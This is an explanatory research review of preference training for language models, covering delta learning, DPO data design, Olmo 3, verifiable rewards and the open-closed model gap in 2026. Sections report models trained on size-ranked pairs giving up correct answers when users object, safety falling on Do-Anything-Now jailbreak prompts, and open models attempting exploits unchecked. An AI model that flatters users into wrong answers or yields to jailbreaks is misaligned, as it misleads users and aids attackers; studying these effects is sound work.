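The main test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same model Ai2 had started from when it trained on pairs labelled mostly by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept Ai2's prompts, dropped about 6,000 duplicates and replaced all the responses. In their best version, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote all 264,806 chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote all the rejected ones, and no model compared them. Writing the responses took about 6% of the computation Ai2's responses had needed.

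The scores below are averages over eleven benchmarks.

| Preference data | Chosen generator's own score | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data, labelled with GPT-4o | many generators | 63.0 |

The model trained on the best judge-free data scored 0.4 points higher than the one trained on the Tülu 3 data. This gap is barely more than the spread Ai2 saw when it repeated its SFT stage with different random seeds, so the result is best read as a tie. Geng and colleagues also found a tie when they trained a different model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, whose score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with Ai2's judged data.

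Qwen 2.5 3B matches the learner on average but is much better at mathematics. It scored 63.1 on MATH, against the learner's 31.2, so the learner's rise to 42.6 there could come from a stronger teacher. The Llama pair gives cleaner evidence because neither model outscored the learner on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The learner started at 76.0%, while Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7% and the 1B model 44.4%. After training on their answers, the learner scored 81.5%.

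### How large the difference has to be

To see how much the quality difference matters, Geng and colleagues paired each of the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5B to 72B, with every other size, which gave 21 datasets. GPT-4o graded 10,000 responses from each model on Tülu 3's scale of 1 to 5. Geng and colleagues used these grades only to measure the quality difference, not for training.

The learner's score rose with the average difference between chosen and rejected responses until that difference reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. GPT-4o gave the chosen responses in the Tülu 3 data an average of 4.44 and those from Qwen 2.5 3B an average of 3.98, but the chosen-rejected difference exceeded 0.55 points in both datasets, which helps to explain why they performed alike.

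The quality of the chosen responses also mattered, but once their generator was about as good as the learner, better generators added little. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is much weaker than the learner, generated the chosen responses, the gain was smaller than its quality difference would predict. DPO on responses from the 3B model beat SFT on responses from the 72B model, probably in part because the learner had already imitated strong demonstrations.

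Training made the learner worse on two datasets, which paired responses from the 72B model with responses from the 32B and 14B models. In both, the paired responses differed little in quality, and the rejected ones were far better than anything the learner would write. During training, the learner became less likely to produce either response in a pair. Geng and colleagues suspect that it was learning to avoid good answers. A lab that wants to rank responses by model size should therefore generate the rejected responses with a model that is clearly worse than the one generating the preferred responses, and preferably not much stronger than the learner.

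### What GPT-4o adds to the same pairs

Geng and colleagues then had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset with the Tülu 3 rating method. Its labels matched the size rule's on 80.5% of pairs and differed on roughly 50,000. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, against 63.4 for the one trained on the size rule's labels.

On the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, the learner trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the other learner's. It scored lower on that benchmark, probably because AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length. Geng and colleagues attribute the extra text to the judge's bias toward long responses. In this dataset, the responses chosen by the size rule were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), perhaps because small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.

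GPT-4o's labels did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The learner scored 62.4 with them and 57.7 with the size rule. A judge's labels can therefore provide information that model size doesn't capture, even if they make no difference to the average.

### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method of sorting points into two classes. Here a model is a list of weights, which can be pictured as an arrow. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the perfect model's, and the smaller the angle, the more accurate the model.

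Two teachers label random points. Training teaches the student to prefer the stronger teacher's labels to the weaker one's, which on average moves the student along the line

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_c - \theta_r).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the student's arrow before training, and $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the arrows of the stronger and weaker teachers, scaled to the same length. The number $\lambda$ grows with the amount of training.

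Each teacher's weight vector has a part that points in the right direction and a part that is error. The stronger teacher has more of the right part, so subtracting the weaker teacher's vector from the stronger's always leaves some of it, however bad both teachers are. The errors remain too, but in a model with thousands of weights they mostly point in directions unrelated to the student's own errors, so a moderate amount of training does more good than harm. Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% would improve a student that is 80% accurate, if the model has more than 2,000 weights.

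The student provably improves, but the improvement can be tiny. If all the errors in this example are at right angles to one another, the formula gives a best possible accuracy of about 80.2%, and training past that point makes the student worse. If the two teachers instead err in the same direction, most of their error cancels in the subtraction, and the student could reach about 87%. This may be one reason to take both generators from the same family, as Geng and colleagues do, although a language model is far more complicated than this classifier.

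### Olmo 3

Ai2, where several of Geng's co-authors work, made delta learning part of its main pipeline. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how Ai2 trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think models write out long reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly.

After SFT, the Think models had learned about as much as they could by imitation, and further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made them worse. Ai2 then used DPO, with the same kind of reasoning from Qwen3 32B as the chosen responses and responses from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones. Training on 200,000 prompts this way raised the 32B Think model from 66.2 to 70.7 on the 2025 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 75.8 to 81.9 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. The model's score for following checkable instructions fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

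This differs from learning from weak data, because Qwen3 32B outscored the learner on 15 of the 17 benchmarks. It shows that a model can still learn from preference pairs after demonstrations from the same generator have stopped helping. Ai2 also had a practical reason to skip the judge, since a judge needs responses from a varied pool of models and few open models published their reasoning.

For the Instruct model, Ai2 mixed judged and unjudged pairs. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, break the data down as follows:

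- 125,000 pairs ranked by size, with Qwen3 32B chosen over Qwen3 0.6B
- 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, with responses from a pool of 23 open models
- 10,000 pairs from conversations with several turns

A stronger closed judge did not improve Ai2's preference pairs until Ai2 also made the rejected responses worse. Ai2 had upgraded the judge from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and replaced the old generators with newer ones, but the resulting data did worse than the older OLMo 2 dataset. Ai2 suspects that the new generators were all so good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. It then made sure that every set included responses from weaker models, and it always rejected the worst response, where Tülu 3 had picked a lower-scoring one at random. The new pairs clearly beat the OLMo 2 data.

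In Ai2's ablation, the size-ranked and judged pairs improved different benchmarks, and the mixture did better overall than either source alone. This is consistent with Geng's relabelling result, because GPT-4o could only choose between the same two responses that the size rule had ranked. For Olmo 3, the judge chose from a pool of responses, which also changed which models' responses went into the data.

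Both kinds of pair favoured long answers; the size-ranked pairs did so because larger models tend to write longer answers. Ai2 therefore limited the difference in length between the paired answers to 100 tokens for chat prompts and conversations. In its example, the model trained with this limit gives a shorter answer that is easier to read.

Closed models also wrote some of the data that no model judged. In some of the 10,000 conversation pairs, the chosen response ends with an answer from GPT-4o and the rejected response ends with one from GPT-3.5. In the reinforcement learning that followed, however, Ai2 used the open-weight Qwen3 32B to judge chat answers.

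### What a fixed pair of generators gives away

When the same two models write every pair, the learner can do well in training by recognising which one wrote a response. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how easy this is. Take some feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as bold text. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen generator's responses that have it and $p_r$ the share of the rejected generator's. If the two models write independently, someone who sees only this feature can pick out the chosen response with accuracy

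$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

Suppose the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, and we guess that a response with bold text came from the larger model. In 56% of pairs, only the larger model's response has bold text, so the guess is right. In 38% of pairs, both responses have it or neither does, and a coin toss is right half the time. This method therefore identifies the larger model's response in 56% + 19% = 75% of pairs.

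Collecting more pairs doesn't lower this figure, because every pair has the same bias. An average over the whole dataset can also hide the bias. If the larger model uses more bold text in maths answers and less in chat, the two models' overall rates may match even though bold text still predicts the chosen answer within each subject. With many generators, the model that uses more bold text is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so bold text predicts the choice less well. Some bias would remain if better models generally used more bold text.

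Curci and colleagues tested this with a dataset that Ai2 had made for its 1B OLMo 2 model. The dataset contains responses from many models, ranked by a judge. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced the responses with new ones from a fixed pair of models, always labelling the larger model's response as preferred. They tried five such pairs with most of the models they trained. The table gives the average change in benchmark scores, in points, after DPO.

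| Learner | Many generators, judged | Single pair, average | Many generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +4.80 | −0.14 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

(The OLMo 2 row averages four benchmarks and the others seven.)

For the last column, they drew responses from nine models without judging the responses. This recovered between a sixth and two-fifths of the gap for three learners and nothing for Mistral. Size is a poor guide to quality across model families, so they ranked the nine models by scores on three benchmarks, which they also used, along with other tests, to evaluate the learners. No test question entered the training data, but the ranking favoured generators that were good at what the tests measured.

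The training records fit the shortcut explanation. Learners trained on single pairs became about 27% better at telling chosen from rejected responses than learners trained on the judged data, but their benchmark scores improved less. Length was one obvious clue, since Qwen3 4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B, while the chosen response was longer in only 55% of the judged pairs.

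The OLMo 2 generators didn't have this length bias, but their pairs still worked poorly. On GSM8K problems, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on eleven formatting features, such as bullet points and boxed answers. It scored 83% (50% is chance) at separating the responses of one OLMo 2 pair, and 100% for another pair chosen to show how extreme the bias can be. They didn't remove these features and retrain, so the evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect.

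The size of the failure may also depend on their choice of pairs. They didn't try Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, which had worked best for Geng and colleagues. One of their pairs, Gemma 2 27B over 9B, uses two models that are both far stronger than a 1B learner, much like the 72B pairs that did harm in Geng's experiments. They did try the Olmo 3 pair, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, and the 1B learner gained only 0.67 points. But that pair's chosen responses were typically 524 characters (roughly 130 tokens) longer than the rejected ones, and they didn't filter by length as Ai2 did for chat.

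Single-pair data often damaged the learner at learning rates that worked well for the judged data, so Curci and colleagues had to search lower rates to compare the two fairly. A lab that swaps size-ranked pairs into an existing recipe without retuning the learning rate could therefore get worse results than the method can give.

### Agreeing with the user

Some habits that a learner picks up from a fixed pair are more serious than formatting. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, or giving up a correct answer because the user objects. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models could answer, then pushed back with phrases such as "Are you sure?" The score is the share of questions on which the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over eleven ways of objecting.

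| Olmo 3 7B | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 12% |
| After DPO on the full mix | 32% |
| After DPO on the size-ranked pairs alone | 35% |
| After DPO on those pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

DPO on only the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged produced less than half of the increase from the full mix. Most of the increase therefore came from the pairs without a judge. In those pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B.

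The data showed few signs of the effect. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations with several turns. Only eleven examples had a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't give up a correct answer in any of them. Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most suspicious by one method didn't reduce the effect. Blank and colleagues trained 15 learners using different pairs of generators and found that the ratio between the two generators' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the learners' rates.

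The same pattern held for Tülu 3. Its original GPT-4o-labelled data slightly lowered sycophancy, while size-ranked pairs on the same prompts more than doubled it. Using a pool of generators seems to protect the learner because the chosen responses don't all come from one very sycophantic model, even though the judge can't detect the problem in any single pair. These tests used 7B and 8B learners and one kind of question, so the effect may differ in larger models.

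Geng and colleagues saw a similar problem with safety. On a set of jailbreak prompts called Do-Anything-Now, Qwen 2.5 3B behaved safely 49.0% of the time and the smaller 1.5B model 77.7%. Preferring the larger model's responses therefore favoured less safe behaviour, and the learner's score fell from 87.7% to 62.3%. The Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 68.7%, so the lack of a judge explains only part of the fall. Before using the size rule, a lab can test both generators on the behaviours it cares about to see which does better on each.

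### Good answers or a big difference?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict Geng's conclusion. It finds that the quality of the chosen response matters most, and that the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses matters much less. Both studies started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the choice of starting model can't explain the disagreement.

In one study, researchers collected several responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and scored them with a separate reward model. When they used better chosen responses but kept the reward difference between chosen and rejected responses about the same, the trained model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 7.1 points in one comparison and 8.7 in another. When they kept the chosen responses fixed and widened the difference by using worse rejected ones, the score rose by only 0.8 and 1.4 points.

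Pan and colleagues also derive what DPO would produce if training ran to the exact minimum of its loss. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The result is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

DPO multiplies the learner's starting probability for each response by a factor that depends on how much more often the response appears among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. One paper concludes that a learner can't reasonably be expected to end up much better than its chosen responses. This holds in one important case, when the rejected responses come from the learner itself and $\beta$ is 1. The distribution of rejected responses, $\pi_l$, then cancels the learner's starting distribution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the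 learner ends up exactly like the generator of the chosen responses. In the paper's experiments, DPO with fixed chosen responses and the learner's own responses as rejected ones scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 35.8 from imitating the chosen responses.

The same formula predicts delta learning, however, when the rejected generator is weaker. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and $\beta$ is 1. The chosen generator is right 60% of the time and the rejected generator 40%, while the learner starts at 70%. The right answer gets a weight of $(0.6/0.4) \times 0.7 = 1.05$ and the wrong one $(0.4/0.6) \times 0.3 = 0.2$. After training, the learner is right $1.05/1.25 = 84\%$ of the time, more often than either generator.

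The formula also predicts the shortcut that Curci and colleagues describe. If the chosen generator uses bold text 80% of the time, the rejected one 30% and the learner 50%, the learner ends up using it 90% of the time. In this example, the use of bold text grows more than accuracy. Real training stops long before the minimum, so these figures show only the direction of the changes.

Much of the remaining conflict comes from the range of quality that each group studied. Geng and colleagues also found that widening the quality difference between paired responses stops helping beyond a certain size, and that gains are smaller when the chosen responses are much worse than the learner's own. Many of Pan's responses came from the older models in UltraFeedback, so the weaker chosen ones may have been below the learner's level, where both groups found that quality matters.

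The two groups still disagree about how much a learner gains from chosen responses that are better than its own. Geng and colleagues saw little further gain on their eleven benchmarks. Pan and colleagues saw large gains, but mainly on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the quality of chat answers. GSM8K rose by only 0.7 and 2.8 points in the same two comparisons. Better chosen responses are probably worth paying for if a developer mostly wants a better chat model. For general ability, a clear difference between responses of about the learner's own quality may be enough.

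### Where the judgement comes from

Delta learning removes the labeller but still depends on capable developers. Alibaba trained the Qwen generators and Meta trained the Llama ones, both with far more computing power than a university group has. Ai2 believes Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models by distillation from its largest one. If so, a small Qwen3 model's answers already reflect some of a much stronger model's judgement. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had also learned from GPT-4o's demonstrations. However, a lab can download both generators and keep them, which avoids the access problems of a closed labeller.

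Delta learning looks especially attractive to a developer whose own model is already the best open-weight one, because the developer could mark that model's answers as chosen and a smaller model's as rejected. Geng and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 prompts, using Llama 3.2 3B as the weaker model. The 8B model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. It fell instead to 63.2 when they reversed the labels and to 62.7 when the model imitated its own answers. The gain is in the direction that delta learning predicts, but 0.4 points is very small beside the 6.2 points that the Qwen pairs gave Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

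## Can better feedback close the gap between open and closed models?

Better feedback can close some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Preference labels mainly change how a model uses abilities it already has. In late 2026, open-weight models trailed furthest on very hard expert questions and long technical projects, where a better labeller helps little. Rewards for answers that a program can check have improved open models much more, but closed developers use them too.

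### How wide the gap was in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which the original GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 157.3, and the best closed model was Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch scored it at 174.

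Epoch had measured the frontier rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the 16.7 points between Kimi K3 and Fable 5.2 convert to

$$\frac{174 - 157.3}{14} \times 12 \approx 14 \text{ months}.$$

The release dates suggest a shorter lag. GPT-5.4 Pro already scored higher than Kimi K3 when OpenAI released it on 5 March, eight months before Fable 5.2. The two estimates differ because closed models gained about 15 points in those eight months, when the old trend predicted fewer than 10. Dividing the score gap by the old rate therefore overestimates the lag.

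The comparison is also between a July model and a November one, because Epoch's September data predates Moonshot's next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The scale shifts a little as Epoch adds results. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the data behind Epoch's May analysis and 161.7 in September, a difference equal to two months of progress at the old rate.

On the September scores alone, the same sum gives 4.4 months. That is close to the average of four months that Epoch AI reported for early 2026. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, reached 4.4 months by a different route, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It used data on how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. (Mozilla advocates for open models.)

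The index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, shows how quickly such figures can change. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when Moonshot announced the model in October. Its score was then 55, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. By late November its score was 47 and Fable 5.2's was 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, so part of the 18-point gap comes from the new tests and part from Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones, could now fall up to nine months behind.

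US government testers tend to find longer lags than Epoch's average. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, by the Chinese developer Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put it about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI had earlier placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Interconnects objected that three of the nine benchmarks drove the DeepSeek result, and that CAISI had run only part of one of them and extrapolated the rest.

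*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, which it defines as tests whose data outsiders can't get. The private figure is probably the better guide to new tasks, because developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to always be catching up with closed ones, but argues that a single figure for the gap hides which capabilities they have matched.

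A lab that wants its own labeller may not have the hardware to run the open model with the best score. Mozilla's suggested setup for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 processors. On the September version of the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model that fitted on one server trailed the leader by 10 points, and the best that fitted on one processor trailed by 23.

### Where the open models trail

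CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show that the gap is uneven. The figures are percentages, and CAISI switched off the extra safety filters on the closed models so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025, competition maths | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
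| FrontierScience, olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixes to real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench, rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench, attacking a browser's code engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

The models score similarly on the maths and GPQA questions, partly because all of them are close to full marks. The open model falls well behind on PortBench and ExploitBench, which require many dependent steps. PortBench is CAISI's private test, so no developer could have trained on it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

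A program scores both tests. On PortBench it runs hidden test cases against the rewritten code, and on ExploitBench it measures how far the attack got. A developer can therefore train a model on such tasks without GPT-5.5 or any other judge to compare attempts, but still needs good training tasks, a great deal of computing power and a model that already succeeds sometimes.

Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowed some of these differences and left others. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the release of the weights by the Chinese technology site IT之家, compares its benchmark scores with those of closed models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, above GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just below Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%). On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard expert questions, it scored 39.4%, while the two closed models scored 65.8% and 60.9%.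 Such knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, and Hong's experiment showed that feedback adds little to it.

### Style, ability and imitation

Since the first open chatbots, researchers have argued about what weaker models can learn from stronger ones. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT. The models had learned its confident, well-organised style, which readers notice first. But in tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data didn't cover well. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data.

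Two years later, DeepSeek reported a much better result for imitation in its paper on R1. It had R1 write out its reasoning on about 800,000 examples, mostly problems, and trained smaller open models to reproduce it. One of them, built on Qwen2.5 32B, solved 72.6% of the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen 32B base model by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's solutions, and it solved 47.0%.

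This doesn't overturn the 2023 finding. The test problems were of the kind R1's examples covered, and Gudibande and colleagues had also seen imitators improve on tasks their data covered. The later model also had a far stronger base than the 2023 imitators, and it could imitate complete working, whereas a ChatGPT answer from 2023 mostly showed the conclusion.

Ai2 had similar success with its Olmo 3 Think models, which imitated reasoning from several open and closed models before preference training and reinforcement learning. According to Ai2's announcement of *Olmo 3*, they score within one or two points overall of Qwen3 models of about the same size. So a small developer can use distillation to catch up with models of similar size, but these results don't show that it can overtake the best model regardless of size that way.

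The gains from imitation came from demonstrations, and there is less evidence that preference labels raise general ability. A 12-billion-parameter model trained on RLAIF-V's labels surpassed GPT-4V in truthfulness but was still nearly ten points behind it on hard questions about images. Labels can also greatly increase or decrease refusals, flattery and response length. Training with Yue and Vance's graders made a model stop naming capitals that it knew, and Blank and colleagues found that one set of preference pairs nearly tripled how often a model gave in to a user's objections.

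Mathematics is the main exception. Preference training raised Tülu 3's score on the MATH benchmark by more than ten points, and Geng's pairs produced as large a gain without a labeller. The most likely explanation is that the model already solved many of these problems some of the time, and training made its better attempts more common. If so, preference labels help an open model most when its earlier training has left its abilities underused, and help less when the model is already well trained.

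### Rewards that need no labeller

Lambert and colleagues called training on checkable outcomes "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" when they used it as the last stage of Tülu 3. The learner attempts a problem several times. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. Training then changes the learner's parameters $\theta$ roughly in proportion to

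$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $k$ is the number of attempts, $\bar r$ is their average reward and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction that makes attempt $y_i$ more likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so the learner shifts towards whatever the successful attempts did.

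If all eight attempts are wrong, every weight is zero and the problem teaches nothing. The same happens when all eight are right. Suppose the learner solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt. The chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

This is 90% for $p = 25\%$, under 8% for $p = 1\%$, and below 1% for $p = 0.1\%$. Ai2's training system for Olmo 3 handles the useless groups by generating new attempts until it has a full batch that carries a signal. But no system can reward a solution that the learner never produces, so pretraining and demonstrations determine which problems this method can work on. A developer with a stronger base model can start on harder ones.

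Within those limits the gains are large. DeepSeek applied the method directly to its pretrained V3 base model, with no SFT and no preference labels, and raised its AIME score from 15.6% to more than 70%. R1, which DeepSeek then built from the same base, combined checkable rewards with other training stages. On Epoch's index, R1 scores 139.7, against 133.1 for the ordinary V3 assistant, which had the same pretraining and was released less than a month earlier. That 6.6-point difference equals nearly six months of progress at the frontier's usual rate.

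Some published gains are less reliable. In its announcement, Ai2 cites research suggesting that Qwen models had seen some of the test problems, or close copies, during pretraining. One of those studies, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), found that a Qwen maths model gained 29.1 points on a standard test when trained with correct rewards and 21.4 points when trained with random ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from such false rewards. A large gain in a Qwen model can therefore come mainly from training that brings out what the model had already learned. Ai2 publishes Olmo's pretraining data partly so that researchers can check for this.

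A more recent comparison is between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, which share the same base. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 another large round of reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The Agent Arena leaderboard estimates how much better or worse a model does than the average model in real working sessions, using signals such as failed commands and users' confirmations, complaints and corrections. K3 scored 0.9% above average and K3.1 Pro scored 5.1% above. On running commands reliably, the score rose from 4.5% below average to 7.9% above. K3.1 Pro became the best open-weight model on the leaderboard and ranked thirteenth overall. Moonshot also replaced some of the model's attention layers, so the extra training may not explain all of the improvement.

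Closed developers also gained from checkable rewards. Epoch's frontier rose by 6 points a year before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and by 14 points a year afterwards. An open developer who adopts these rewards is therefore keeping pace with rivals who already use them. To close the gap, it would have to use them better or have more tasks and computing power. Chinese developers have trouble getting the advanced chips.

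### What is left for judges

No program can mark a letter of condolence, decide whether a borderline request deserves a refusal, or tell whether a 40-page market report would satisfy a client. A rubric, like the weighted checklists in Hong and colleagues' maths experiment, makes such work more nearly checkable. With $w_i$ as the weight of a criterion, and $c_i$ as 1 if the grader finds it met and 0 if not, the reward is

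$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Take the question "I feel fine, so can I stop my blood pressure tablets?", with an invented rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises speaking to the prescriber before stopping | 5 | yes | no |
| Explains that high blood pressure often has no symptoms | 3 | yes | no |
| Asks about side effects | 2 | no | yes |
| Uses plain language | 1 | yes | yes |

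Answer A scores 9/11 (0.82) and answer B scores 3/11 (0.27). If the grader wrongly marked A as failing the most important criterion, A would drop to 0.36 and still beat B.

Splitting the verdict into separate criteria makes a weaker grader more useful, for the same reason it helped RLAIF-V. Suppose one answer meets eight of ten equally weighted criteria and another meets six, and the grader gets each criterion wrong a tenth of the time, at random. It ranks the two answers correctly about 88% of the time, counting a tie as half. A grader that errs a fifth of the time is still right about 75% of the time. These figures assume that the grader's mistakes are independent. If a confident tone sways the grader on every criterion, adding more criteria won't help.

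The best direct comparison of an open and a closed rubric grader is Hong and colleagues' maths experiment. Checklists from the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B produced about 90% of the gain from GPT-5.2's checklists, although Qwen was worse at maths. Maths is an easy case for a grader, however, because both models could solve most of the problems and so could specify reasonably well what a good solution should contain.

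Open and closed judges also perform similarly on matters of taste, but neither does well. In the study of advertisements in chatbot answers, Kimi K3 came within a point of the best closed judge, and both were right only about half the time. For writing and advice, choosing between open and closed labellers may matter less than choosing between using any model and collecting some human judgements.

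Safety looks like a weaker area for open graders. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused a set of tasks that involved building working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 also attempted exploits without its safeguards stopping it. These tests measured what the models would do, and a model might still recognise a dangerous answer when grading one. But a lab that used either model to label safety data without checking could teach its learner the same leniency. Writing the refusal policy into the rubric would reduce the risk, since the grader would only have to decide whether an answer broke a stated rule.

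The answer is least clear for long tasks. A grader may have to read hundreds of steps to find the one that went wrong, and Don-Yehiya's results suggest it will overlook the kind of error it would make itself. A program can check parts of such work, such as whether files exist and commands ran, and users can supply further feedback. Agent Arena's signals come from people correcting or accepting the work, information that neither open nor closed labellers have. A company with many users can collect this feedback but a university group mostly can't, so it could widen the gap.

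### How much of the catching up is distillation?

US officials and some American laboratories attribute much of the recent progress of Chinese open models to distillation from closed ones. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, alleged that Moonshot had built a platform for large-scale distillation that could switch between ways of reaching American models, according to a news report carried by Formosa Deportiva. Some researchers, including Nathan Lambert, doubt that distillation explains so much, because public research shows little evidence of so large an effect.

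Published experiments give some support to each side. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were enough to greatly improve a 32-billion-parameter model's mathematics, so the volumes that Anthropic alleges are not trivial. Anthropic alleges sixteen times as many exchanges for MiniMax, about four times as many for Moonshot and less than a fifth as many for DeepSeek. But the 800,000 examples contained R1's full reasoning, which closed developers now hide or summarise, and the model trained on them was much smaller than R1.

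Imitation has done less for learners that were already strong. Chi's stronger learners gained only about half a point from GPT-5-Chat's answers, and Olmo 3 got worse when it was trained further to imitate Qwen3 32B. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and beats Claude Fable 5.1 on some tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 (65.7% against 57.9%). Copying Fable's answers could have given Moonshot a better starting point, but it can't easily explain a higher score than Fable's. Moonshot's later reinforcement learning is the more natural explanation.

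The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on hacking tests. On the general index, the model was within about five points of the best closed model in September. But in the joint British and American evaluation, it never reached the most serious level of attack in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average. Distillation is a plausible explanation because closed providers block many hacking requests, so a model trained on their answers would have few hacking answers to learn from. However, a developer that spent less effort on hacking would see the same weakness, and GLM-5.2's even worse results on these tests don't help to tell the two explanations apart.

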